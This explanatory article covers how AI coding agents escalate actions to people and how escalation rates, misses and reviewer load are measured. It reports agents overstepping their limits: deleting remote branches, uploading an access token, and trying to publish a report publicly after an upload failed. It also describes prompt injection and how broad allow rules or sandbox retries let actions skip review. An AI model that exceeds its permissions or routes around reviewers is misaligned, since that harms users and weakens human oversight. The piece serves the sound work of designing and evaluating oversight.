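# The escalation rate of AI agents and what it reveals about human oversight

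## What it means for an agent to escalate an action

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, calling an outside service or sending a message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses roughly this definition and found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool use it sampled from Anthropic's customers. The best documented agents are therefore coding agents: Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and the agent in the Cursor code editor. A user gives such an agent a task, such as fixing a bug. The agent then gathers context, acts and verifies the results, a loop Anthropic describes for Claude Code. Each command, file edit or message is one action. A session is one continuous piece of work for a user and usually contains many actions.

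Most of these actions are harmless, but some are not. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, agents at the company have deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and have uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be so eager to finish the task that it goes further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. An attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it published the list.

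Whether an action is dangerous often depends on what the user wanted. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command to delete remote branches, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The same command would have been fine if the user had asked for it more explicitly.

One defence is to escalate an agent's action, which means that the agent, or the software around it, puts the action or a question to a person who must respond before the agent continues. The escalation rate is the number of escalations divided by a stated total, such as all the actions the agent proposed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 ask users to approve individual actions while the agent works, and 16 let users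 limit what the agent can access.

### From a proposed command to a running one

When the model inside Claude Code proposes `npm test`, the command that runs a JavaScript project's tests, the program around the model first checks whether the command may run. The program enforces the permission rules, so telling the model to be careful does not change what the program allows.

The check begins with standing rules, which Anthropic divides into deny, ask and allow rules. The program tries them in that order and applies the first match. A deny rule blocks the command, and an ask rule brings up a prompt even if an allow rule also matches. If the user has an allow rule for `npm test`, and no deny or ask rule matches, the command runs without a prompt.

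A sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, can also make a prompt unnecessary. In Claude Code the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, not the agent's file-editing tools. If a user turns it on and chooses to approve sandboxed commands automatically, most of them run without a prompt. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may try it again outside. The user's settings determine who approves the second attempt, and Anthropic warns that an allow rule matching the command also lets it run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

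If neither a rule nor the sandbox settles the matter, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In auto mode, a second model reviews the action and allows or blocks it in place of the user. Anthropic has made this the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Most file reads and edits to project files skip the reviewer, while most shell commands and network requests go to it. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what the reviewer receives, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex does receive the agent's visible messages, along with the output of its tools, but not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

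When the automatic reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task, so the block is not an escalation. Claude Code resumes prompting the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, although the agent may ask sooner. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and the user then had to say what should happen next.

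In Manual mode there is no automatic reviewer, and `npm test` produces an approval prompt unless a rule or the sandbox has already cleared it. The prompt shows the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and up to four answers:

- "Yes" runs the command once.
- "Yes, and don't ask again" runs it and saves an allow rule for later sessions in the same repository.
- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" runs it and hands later decisions to the automatic reviewer.
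- "No" stops the command. If the user adds a comment, the agent carries on with that comment as the reason for the refusal; otherwise it normally stops and waits.

Two of the four answers reduce the number of prompts the user will see later. The escalation rate therefore depends partly on how people have answered before, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

The choice of reviewer has a larger effect. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 ran within the sandbox and 720 needed to go beyond it. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted a user. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The share of actions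 escalated to the user is therefore 7.2% with manual approval and 0.03% with automatic review. These rates vary with the task and the user's sandbox configuration.

### Four ways in which people become involved

An approval prompt is the form of human involvement that the software around the agent triggers, rather than the agent itself. It appears whenever an action meets certain conditions, whether or not the model doubts the action.

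An agent can also decide to ask a question. Claude Code has a tool that lets the agent ask the user one to four multiple-choice questions, such as which database to use for a new project. Anthropic says that both approval requests and these questions pause the agent until it gets a response, however long that takes. OpenClaw's *Ask user* describes a similar tool in another agent, reserved for decisions that belong to the user rather than routine confirmation.

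Questions and approval prompts both count as escalations because the agent cannot go on without an answer, but they are not equally good indicators of danger. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons Claude Code stopped on its own in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while only 11% of the stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. A count that combines questions and approval prompts will therefore include much ordinary design discussion.

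In an interruption, by contrast, the person steps in without being asked. In the same study, users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). An interruption can prevent harm only if the person is watching and acts in time. In GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, for example, a user can cancel the current operation, but GitHub notes that a file write already in progress will still complete.

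Finally, a person can review the work afterwards. Anthropic's Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit project files freely while the user reads the changes later, and a command that returns the code to an earlier point in the session. Reviewing afterwards works well for source files but does not help much once an agent has emailed a customer or posted a password in public.

An agent escalates an action only if it waits for an answer before acting, so interrupting the agent or reviewing its work later does not count. An agent's escalation rate can therefore be close to zero even when a developer supervises it closely by watching the screen and reading every change.

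### Two routes to a missed harm

A missed harm is a harmful action that ran because nobody escalated it or because a person approved it. The table shows what can happen to a proposed action.

| What happens to the action | If it is dangerous | If it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| It runs without escalation | Missed harm: the filter let it through | Work continues undisturbed |
| A rule or automatic reviewer blocks it, with no escalation | No harm | False alarm; the agent has to find another way |
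| A person receives it and refuses | No harm | Needless interruption and lost work |
| A person receives it and allows it | Missed harm: the person let it through | Needless interruption, then work continues |

"Filter" here means the rules, the sandbox and any automatic reviewer, which together decide whether an action reaches a person. A dangerous action can get past the filter in several ways. An allow rule may be too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which covers almost anything a program can do. The sandbox may permit the harmful act, so the request never reaches a reviewer. Or the reviewer may misclassify the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

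Trębacz and colleagues write that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences because of fatigue or a lack of expertise. The prompt may also give users too little information. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, point out that a command such as `python script.py` may be safe or unsafe depending on what is in the file, which is why Cursor's automatic reviewer can open files before it decides. A person who reads only the command line doesn't know what the file contains. Users of Claude Code allow 97% of the prompts they see, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of those approvals were careless.

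To illustrate the basic measures, suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A filter allows 960 to run, blocks none, and escalates the other 40 to a person. Of those 40, 8 are dangerous and 32 are harmless. The person refuses 6 of the dangerous actions and allows the other 34 escalated actions.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Escalations as a share of all actions | 40 of 1,000, or 4% |
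| Prevalence | Dangerous actions as a share of all proposed actions | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |
| Detection rate of the filter | Share of dangerous actions that it flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Miss rate of the filter | Share of dangerous actions that it lets through | 2 of 10, or 20% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless actions that it flags | 32 of 990, or about 3% |
| Precision | Share of flagged actions that are dangerous | 8 of 40, or 20% |
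| Approval rate | Share of approval prompts that the person allows | 34 of 40, or 85% |

The person's detection rate is 6 out of 8, or 75%. The filter misses two dangerous actions and the person misses another two, so four get through. Together, the filter and the person stop 60% of the dangerous actions, considerably fewer than a reader might expect from the filter's 80% detection rate.

Developers often call the detection rate "recall", the miss rate the "false-negative rate", and the false-alarm rate the "false-positive rate". Improving one of these measures usually worsens another. Anthropic's reviewer first applies a quick check that errs towards blocking, then re-examines whatever that check flagged. The second check removes most of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through. OpenAI made a similar trade-off in an automatic reviewer of finished code, giving up some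 recall for precision because it reasoned that people bypass a system that raises too many false alarms.

Precision also depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are. If only 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, and the filter kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision would fall from 20% to about 2%. The person would review roughly forty harmless requests for every dangerous one. The escalation rate would fall only from 4% to a little over 3%, even though dangerous actions would be one-tenth as common.

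The same escalation rate of 4% can occur with very different amounts of harm. In the example, four dangerous actions ran. If the agent had proposed nothing dangerous, all 40 escalations would have been false alarms and no harm would have followed. If the filter had been unable to recognise danger, the 40 escalated actions might all have been harmless while the 10 dangerous actions ran without a prompt. A low rate may therefore mean that the agent is safe or that the filter misses dangerous actions.

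A high escalation rate is just as ambiguous. A filter that escalates 400 of the 1,000 actions might catch all 10 dangerous ones. A person who reads each request carefully could then refuse all 10, but an overloaded person who habitually presses "Yes" would let them all run. The number of missed harms depends on how common dangerous actions are and how well the filter and the person detect them, and the escalation rate does not determine any of these. An ordinary log would record the 40 prompts and the 34 approvals, but not which two approvals were mistakes or which two dangerous actions ran without a prompt. Telling whether the rate is related to harms that get past oversight therefore also requires other kinds of evidence.

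## Calculating the rate: what to count and what to divide by

One deployment can have several escalation rates, because an analyst can count different events and divide them by different totals. In the Codex snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published in April 2026, for example, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the automatic reviewer. The reviewer denied 7 of them, and 3 of those denials led the agent to ask the user.

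| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions needing review | 720 of 10,000 | 7.2% |
| Reviewed actions denied | 7 of 720 | about 1% |
| All actions denied | 7 of 10,000 | 0.07% |
| Denials that reached a person | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Reviewed actions that reached a person | 3 of 720 | 0.4% |
| All actions that reached a person | 3 of 10,000 | 0.03% |

The word "escalation" can refer to more than one of these rows. OpenAI uses it for any request to leave the sandbox, even one that a model answers, which gives a rate of 7.2%. If an escalation has to reach a person, the rate is 0.03%.

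OpenAI also publishes an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% for all actions. This matches the 9,993 actions in the snapshot that were not denied, but 9,280 of those ran in the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 99.0% of the requests it reviewed in the snapshot and 99.1% of those in a sample of internal traffic from March 2026.

Manual approval would have sent users 240 times as many requests as automatic review did. Trębacz and colleagues put the ratio at roughly 200. The figure of 720 counts every request as a separate prompt, but according to OpenAI (2026), a Codex user can approve a type of action for the rest of the session and would then see fewer prompts. The figure of 3 is also very small. If it were an observed count of independent events, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000 actions, and the ratio could be anywhere from about 80 to more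 than 1,100.

### From actions to sessions

Users experience an agent in sessions, so a product team may prefer to report the share of sessions that stop for a person. Gomes and McPeak give both per-action and per-chat figures for Cursor. The automatic reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode interrupt the user at least once. Besides having different denominators, the two figures count different events, since many blocks never interrupt the user.

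A simple formula connects the two kinds of rate. Let *p* be the probability that any one action reaches a person, and assume that it is the same for every action and that the actions are independent. The probability that one action does not reach a person is 1 − *p*. For a session of *n* actions, the probability that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Therefore:

Probability of at least one escalation in a session = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

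The table applies this to the two rates from OpenAI's snapshot.

| Actions in the session | Automatic review (*p* = 0.03%) | Manual approval (*p* = 7.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 53% |
| 100 | 3% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 26% | almost 100% |

At a rate of 3 in 10,000 actions, therefore, about a quarter of sessions with 1,000 actions contain at least one escalation. At the higher rate, almost every session of 100 actions contains one, so the share of sessions with an escalation can hardly rise further. The average number of escalations per session, *n* × *p*, is more informative there. It is about 7 in a session of 100 actions and 72 in a session of 1,000.

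Cursor's two percentages don't establish how often a block interrupts the user, because that depends on the number of reviewed actions per chat. By the same formula, if a typical chat contained ten reviewed actions, a block rate of 4% would put at least one block in 34% of chats. Fewer than one block in five could then interrupt the user if only 7% of chats had an interruption. If a typical chat contained two reviewed actions, almost nine blocks in ten would have to interrupt the user. Gomes and McPeak do not give the number of reviewed actions per chat, but they do report that the agent can continue without the user in most blocked cases, which fits the longer chats better.

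They also compare the 7%, which is a share of chats, with the roughly 40% of actions that some enterprise customers had previously seen blocked. If each action had an independent 40% chance of being blocked, over 99% of chats with ten actions would contain a block. The change may therefore be larger than "from 40% to 7%" suggests, but the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

Real sessions also vary widely in length, so putting the average length into the formula gives the wrong answer. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the newsletter jellyfishresearch, reports that the median Claude Code session in its data lasted one minute, while the longest 0.1% ran for 94 minutes or more. If 99 sessions have 10 actions each, one has 1,010, and 1% of actions reach a person, the average length is 20 actions and the formula gives 18%. The correct figure is about 10%, because most sessions are short.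 The one long session would account for about half of all the escalations but only 1% of the sessions.

Two per-session rates can also count different things. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that at Gusto, a software company, roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a denial by Claude Code's automatic reviewer. That figure includes sessions in which the agent recovered from the denial and never asked anyone, so it isn't directly comparable to Cursor's 7%.

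Some developers divide by time instead. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This measure depends on the agent's speed as well as on oversight. Anthropic notes that one of its models produces output 2.5 times faster in fast mode. A faster agent takes more actions per minute, so the time between stops can shrink even if the same share of actions reaches a person.

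### What distorts the count

Allow rules reduce the number of prompts, and they also change any rate calculated as a share of reviewed actions. According to Anthropic, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. If Codex users had written rules that let 360 of the 713 approved actions run without review, the reviewer would have seen the remaining 360 actions and still denied 7. The share of reviewed actions denied would have doubled from 1% to 2%, even though the agent and the reviewer behaved the same. OpenAI advises users to keep routine actions away from the reviewer with narrow rules and a well-chosen sandbox. So Cursor's block rate of 4% is not evidence that its reviewer is stricter than OpenAI's, because Cursor's reviewer may receive fewer routine requests.

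Changing the permission mode can also change which actions are reviewed. According to Anthropic, when a user switches Claude Code to auto mode, it sets aside allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every `python` command. Commands that used to run without a check then go to the reviewer, so comparing refusals before and after the switch would cover two different sets of actions.

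**Joined commands.** An agent can join several shell commands on one line with `&&`. Anthropic's automatic reviewer treats the whole chain as one action, but according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, each command in the chain needs its own matching permission rule. A single "don't ask again" can save up to five rules.

The effect on the rate depends on which commands are chained together. For example, an agent might run 100 commands, 5 of which need approval. If it runs them one at a time, it escalates 5 of 100 actions, or 5%. If it runs them in 20 chains of five, and the 5 commands fall in different chains, it escalates 5 of 20, or 25%. If all 5 are in the same chain, it escalates 1 of 20, which is 5% again, but the user answers one prompt instead of five.

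Products also differ in how much they put into one request. Wang and colleagues found products that ask for approval of a single action, a set of file changes, a wider permission or an entire plan. One approved plan may cover hundreds of actions. Rejection rates also differ by type of request. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. At those rates, 100 plans and 900 prompts would have a combined rejection rate of 6.6%, and equal numbers of each would have a rate of 21%.

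**Subagents.** An agent can hand part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer checks the handover, the subagent's actions and finally its full history, although at that last point it can only add a warning. An analyst could count the whole delegation as one action or count every step the subagent took. If one of the subagent's 200 steps reached the user, the rate would be 100% by the first method and 0.5% by the second. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a guide to Claude Code's logs, describes an event that records how many tool calls each finished subagent made, so an analyst can at least add them to the total.

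**Refusals that never reach a person.** The coding agent Devin can run subagents in the background, where they cannot prompt the user, and it automatically denies them any tool the user has not already approved. Moving work into the background therefore reduces the number of prompts, whatever the subagent tries to do. According to Anthropic, when a program rather than a person is running Claude Code, it similarly denies calls that would need approval unless a rule or the surrounding program approves them. In auto mode without a user interface, Claude Code ends the process after repeated denials because there is nobody to prompt, so the escalation rate of such runs is zero by design.

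According to OpenAI, Codex also aborts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews. An analyst has to decide whether to count an aborted turn as an escalation, since the user finds the work stopped but hasn't been asked about a particular action. Codex reports reviewer timeouts separately from denials, and counting timeouts as denials will overstate how often the reviewer objected.

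**Reviews outside the log.** Vorwerck describes a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before it acts, built by an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro. The hook sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Claude Code's logs give all hook decisions the same label, so they would not show which actions a person had reviewed in Slack and which the small model had approved.

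Anthropic has the same difficulty with its business customers, because a person may later check the output of an agent that seems to work alone, in a system Anthropic cannot see. Similarly, the data behind jellyfishresearch's study do not show whether a person who typed during a run was stopping the agent or giving it more information.

**Ambiguous log entries.** Claude Code logs the source of each permission decision, but the label "config" covers several sources, including allow rules, the permission mode, permissions given earlier in the session and tools that are always safe. The log does not show which one applied. The meaning of the labels also depends on how Claude Code is running. If a user permanently approves `npm test` and the agent then runs it 49 more times, Claude Code logs one decision by the user and 49 by "config" in an interactive session. When another program runs Claude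 Code through Anthropic's developer kit, all 50 are logged as the user's decisions.

The rate also depends on which events an analyst counts and where. Claude Code writes a result event only when a tool has run, so an analyst who counts approvals from result events will find that people approved 100% of the actions. Refusals appear only in the decision events. Anthropic also lets developers write their own function to handle approval requests, but calls that a rule has already approved never reach it, so a developer who counts actions inside that function will leave many out of the total.

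When a log does not record human involvement, researchers can use a model to infer it from the text. Anthropic did this with Claude and estimated that a person was involved in 73% of its customers' tool calls. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimate as an upper bound.

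Errors of this kind do the most damage when escalations are rare. Imagine 10,000 actions, of which 100 reached a person. A model that recognises all 100, but mislabels 2% of the other 9,900, reports 298 escalations and nearly triples the rate. An analyst who has measured the model's errors by hand can correct for them:

True rate = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

Here *d* is the share of real escalations that the model labels correctly, and *f* is the share of other actions that it mislabels as escalations. In the example, (2.98% − 2%) ÷ (100% − 2%) gives the correct rate of 1%. If *f* is uncertain by a percentage point, however, the correction cannot distinguish a rate of 1% from zero.

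### Why actions in the same session are not independent

Actions in the same session affect each other. A user who answers "don't ask again" prevents later prompts for the same command. An agent that is denied an action may try something similar, and the reviewer may deny that too. When Claude Code reaches its limit on denials, it goes back to asking the user, so several prompts can arrive close together. Sessions also differ from the start. Deploying a website involves more network requests than correcting its text, and some users have much broader allow rules than others.

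When escalations cluster, fewer sessions contain one. If 100 sessions of 100 actions each produce 100 escalations in total, the rate per action is 1%, and the formula for independent actions predicts that 63% of sessions will stop at least once. If all the escalations came from ten sessions, with ten in each, only 10% of sessions would stop.

Clustering also makes a rate less certain than the number of actions suggests. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p* based on *N* independent actions is approximately *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For 720 of 10,000 actions, this gives 6.7% to 7.7%. If the actions come from sessions of equal length, the variance should be larger by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

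Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

In this formula, *m* is the number of actions per session, and the correlation *ρ* measures how similar the actions within a session are. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if every action in a session has the same outcome. Trębacz and colleagues do not say how many sessions their 10,000 actions came from. If there were 100 sessions of 100 actions and *ρ* were only 0.1, the design effect would be 10.9. The 10,000 actions would then contain about as much information as 920 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 5.5% and 8.9%. If *ρ* were 1, the interval would run from about 2% to 12%.

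The problem is worse for rare events. If the three stops in the snapshot had all come from one user with a faulty network setting, they would be evidence of a single fault, and the rate for everyone else would be zero.

Anthropic shows Wilson intervals, a standard confidence interval for proportions, around the share of turns that users interrupt. These intervals treat turns as independent, but the same user may contribute hundreds of them, so the intervals are probably too narrow, particularly for the most experienced users. Even without a correction for this, Anthropic found that the intervals for this group were too wide to confirm whether the interruption rate was levelling off.

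An analyst who has user identifiers can get a more realistic interval by repeatedly drawing whole users at random, with replacement, recalculating the rate each time and reporting the spread. Drawing whole users keeps each person's actions together. Anthropic instead drew 998,481 individual tool calls at random from its customers' traffic. This sample describes the traffic well, but it gives long workflows more weight than short ones. It also can't be used to calculate a rate per session, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into sessions.

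### What to publish with a rate

Two escalation rates can be compared only if their publishers explain how they measured them. The records kept by Anthropic's platform for hosted agents are a good starting point. For each tool call, they include the result of the permission check ("allow", "ask" or "deny") and usually the policy that produced it. A published rate needs the same information in aggregate, plus a definition of the units and the number of sessions and users. The table lists the minimum a publisher should report and applies it to OpenAI's snapshot and Cursor's figure for interrupted chats.

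| What to state | Trębacz and colleagues | Gomes and McPeak |
|---|---|---|
| The event counted | Reviews, denials and stops to ask the user, each separately | At least one interruption of the user |
| The total | 10,000 actions | Chats in Auto-review mode; number not given |
| What counts as one action or session, including joined commands and subagents | Not given | Not given |
| What ran without review | 9,280 actions inside the sandbox | Actions covered by allow rules or the sandbox; number not given |
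| Who or what decided | Automatic reviewer, then the user after 3 denials | Automatic reviewer, then the user after some blocks |
| What happened when nobody could answer | Not given | Not given |
| Number of sessions and users, and the spread of session lengths | Not given | Not given |
| Where and when | Inside OpenAI; published April 2026 | Cursor users worldwide, soon after launch |

Publishers should give raw counts wherever they can. Trębacz and colleagues gave a count at each step, so a reader can calculate six rates from their snapshot. A reader given only the effective approval rate of 99.93% could not work out that the agent had stopped to ask a user three times.

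## Theory: how many actions should be escalated

Even a careful measurement of an agent's escalation rate doesn't show whether the rate is too high or too low. Escalating every action would save the user little work, but with no escalation the agent would carry out all its mistakes. The usual starting point is to compare, for each action, the burden of asking with the harm an error would cause.

### The cost threshold

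DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, consider an agent that has decided what it would do and estimates the probability *p* that this is what the person wants. If the agent escalates, the person spends time and effort worth *A*. If the agent acts, there is no cost when it is right and a cost *E* when it is wrong, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *E*. Escalating is cheaper when *A* is less than (1 − *p*) × *E*. Dividing both sides by *E* and rearranging gives the rule:

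Escalate if *p* < 1 − *A*/*E*

The confidence threshold for acting depends only on how many times worse an error is than a question. If an error is 4 times as bad, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. An agent that is 90% sure should act in the first case, where its expected loss from acting is equivalent to 0.4 questions, and ask in the second, where the loss is equivalent to 10. Naming a variable badly might be near the lower ratio, and wrongly deleting a colleague's remote branches near the higher one.

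The rule applies to single actions, so the escalation rate it produces depends on the mix of actions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions. It has a 99.9% chance of being right about each of 900 actions, a 95% chance for each of another 80, and a 60% chance for each of the last 20. The table gives the expected loss under four policies, measured in questions, assuming people always answer correctly.

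| Policy | Actions escalated | Expected errors | Cost if an error costs 4 | Cost if an error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 12.9 | 52 | 1,290 |
| Ask below 75% | 20 (2%) | 4.9 | 40 | 510 |
| Ask below 99% | 100 (10%) | 0.9 | 104 | 190 |
| Always ask | 1,000 (100%) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The best of these rates is 2% when errors do little harm and 10% when they do a lot of harm. If the agent had a 99.9% chance of being right about each of the 1,000 actions, it would not ask about any of them under either threshold.

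The rule also depends on an accurate *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in the agent's estimates raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further. At the 75% threshold, an agent that overestimates its chances by 10 percentage points will act whenever its true chance is at least 65%. Acting instead of asking then adds at most 0.4 times the cost of a question to the expected cost of an action. At the 99% threshold, the same bias leads the agent to act at a true chance of 89%, which adds 10 times the cost of a question. Overconfidence therefore does the most damage where errors are most serious. The same study found that language models are often miscalibrated and differ widely in when they escalate.

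The idea is much older than AI agents. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow (1970) with the cost-based model of a classifier that can decline to decide uncertain cases. Under Chow's rule, the classifier rejects a case when its best guess is too unlikely to be right. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), this rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are wrong. The paper proposes separate thresholds for different classes. By analogy, a developer might set one threshold for file deletions and another for network requests if the agent misjudges them in different ways.

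In a more recent, related approach called learning to defer, developers train a model to decide which cases to pass to a human expert. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training counts an error when the system keeps a case that the classifier gets wrong or passes on a case that the expert gets wrong. Passing on a difficult case therefore helps only if the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier.

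DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they assume known, fixed costs. Their model also does not account for people answering wrongly. Both assumptions become important once an agent sends many requests to the same person.

### Why the rate does not fix the number of misses

The threshold can help a designer choose which actions to escalate. Someone who sees only the resulting rate has much less to go on, because three quantities produce it:

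Escalation rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

The first part is the dangerous actions the filter catches, and the second is the harmless actions it flags by mistake. The formula assumes that a person receives everything the filter flags. If an automatic reviewer blocks some of those actions itself, the formula still gives the share flagged, but fewer reach a person.

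Consider two systems that each escalate 100 of 10,000 actions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | 1% | 1% |
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 1% |
| Dangerous actions proposed | 10 | 100 |
| Detection rate of the filter | 90% | 50% |
| Dangerous actions escalated | 9 | 50 |
| Harmless actions escalated | 91 | 50 |
| Precision | 9% | 50% |
| Dangerous actions not escalated | 1 | 50 |

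System B lets 50 times as many dangerous actions run without a prompt as System A does. But a manager who looked only at the prompts would probably prefer System B, because half of its prompts concern a real danger, compared with 9% of System A's.

When dangerous actions are rare, almost all escalations are false alarms. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes a fraud-detection experiment in which people with limited capacity review only the applications that a model flags. The experiment sets the alert rate by fixing the model's false-alarm rate at 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. If one application in 1,000 were fraudulent, the 5% setting would flag about 5% of all applications whether the model caught every fraud or none.

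A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose System B's escalation rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. Three different changes could have caused this:

| What changed in System B | New escalation rate | Dangerous actions not escalated |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stopped raising false alarms | 0.5% | 50 |
| The agent stopped proposing dangerous actions | 0.5% | 0 |
| The filter stopped recognising danger | 0.5% | 100 |

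The escalation rate limits how many dangerous actions a filter can catch. If 1% of 10,000 actions are dangerous and a filter escalates only 0.4% of the 10,000, it misses at least 60 of the 100 dangerous actions, even if every action it escalates is dangerous. To apply this limit, an analyst needs an estimate of how common dangerous actions are, which an ordinary log does not contain.

### Adding the person who answers

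The misses counted so far are the filter's alone. To include the person's, let the human detection rate be the share of escalated dangerous actions that the person refuses. Filter and person together stop a share equal to the product of their detection rates, so:

Missed harms = actions × prevalence × (1 − filter detection × human detection)

If an automatic reviewer blocks some dangerous actions without asking, those also count as stopped, and the formula needs an extra term for them.

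If the person refuses 75% of dangerous requests, System A has 10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.75), or about 3, missed harms, and System B has about 63. If the person refuses only 20%, the figures rise to about 8 and 90. The escalation rate is 1% in all four cases.

A developer can also use the formula to decide what to improve. Suppose System A's filter catches 90% of dangerous actions and the person refuses half of those. On average, 5.5 dangerous actions in 10 get through. Raising the filter's detection rate to 99% would reduce this only to about 5, while raising the person's refusal rate to 75% would reduce it to about 3. Experiments on how many dangerous actions people catch therefore matter as much as tests of filters.

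Developers have to measure the human detection rate on the actions that the filter escalates. The filter may catch mostly obvious dangers that a person would also recognise, such as a command to erase a disk. A rate measured on a random sample of dangerous actions may therefore be too low for the obvious cases that reach people, and it doesn't measure how many subtle dangers the filter misses.

A designer cannot choose the filter's and the person's detection rates independently, because escalating more actions gives the person more to read. If the filter detects 80% of harmful actions and the person detects 75% of those, together they catch 60%. Raising the filter's rate to 100% therefore reduces missed harms only if the person's rate stays above 60%, and increases them if it falls below that.

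### When requests arrive faster than people can answer

Even a careful reviewer can only handle so many requests an hour. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for controlling agents while they run, treats escalation as a queue. Requests arrive at random at an average rate *λ*, and each of *c* reviewers can handle *μ* requests an hour. Utilisation, the share of the reviewers' capacity in use, is *λ*/(*c* × *μ*). The average wait before a reviewer starts on a request is:

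Average wait = probability that a request has to wait ÷ (*c* × *μ* − *λ*)

As *λ* approaches the reviewers' total capacity, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows quickly. With a single reviewer, the probability of waiting equals the utilisation, which makes examples easy to calculate.

Suppose one person takes two minutes on average to handle a request, and so can handle 30 an hour. Each agent proposes 100 actions an hour and escalates 7.2% of them, the rate under manual approval in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex. The last column uses the standard formula for this kind of queue.

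| Agents | Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Requests that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 24% | 38 seconds | 0.5% |
| 2 | 14.4 | 48% | 2 minutes | 4% |
| 3 | 21.6 | 72% | 5 minutes | 18% |
| 4 | 28.8 | 96% | 48 minutes | 79% |
| 5 | 36 | over 100% | grows without limit | eventually all |

Adding a fourth agent increases the average wait from 5 minutes to 48 without changing the escalation rate. At the 0.03% rate for automatic review in OpenAI's snapshot, 720 agents would produce as many requests as three do here. In reality, each agent stops while it waits, so the queue would not grow forever, but agents would stand idle. However, escalations often come in clusters, which makes waits longer than in this model.

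Besanson compares the wait with the action's reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo the action without the cost growing. If the expected wait is longer than the window, escalating is useless as a safeguard. For example, when a check discovers a problem after the agent has acted, a reviewer who reaches the request too late can no longer reverse the damage. If the system instead holds the action until someone answers, the window serves as a deadline.

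In Besanson's worked example, an agent that wants to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more must wait for a procurement manager to decide. If no decision arrives within 600 seconds, the system refuses the order. Keeping the average wait under this limit doesn't prevent all such refusals. With three agents and the reviewer in the table above, the average wait would be well under 600 seconds, but 18% of requests would still time out before the reviewer started reading them.

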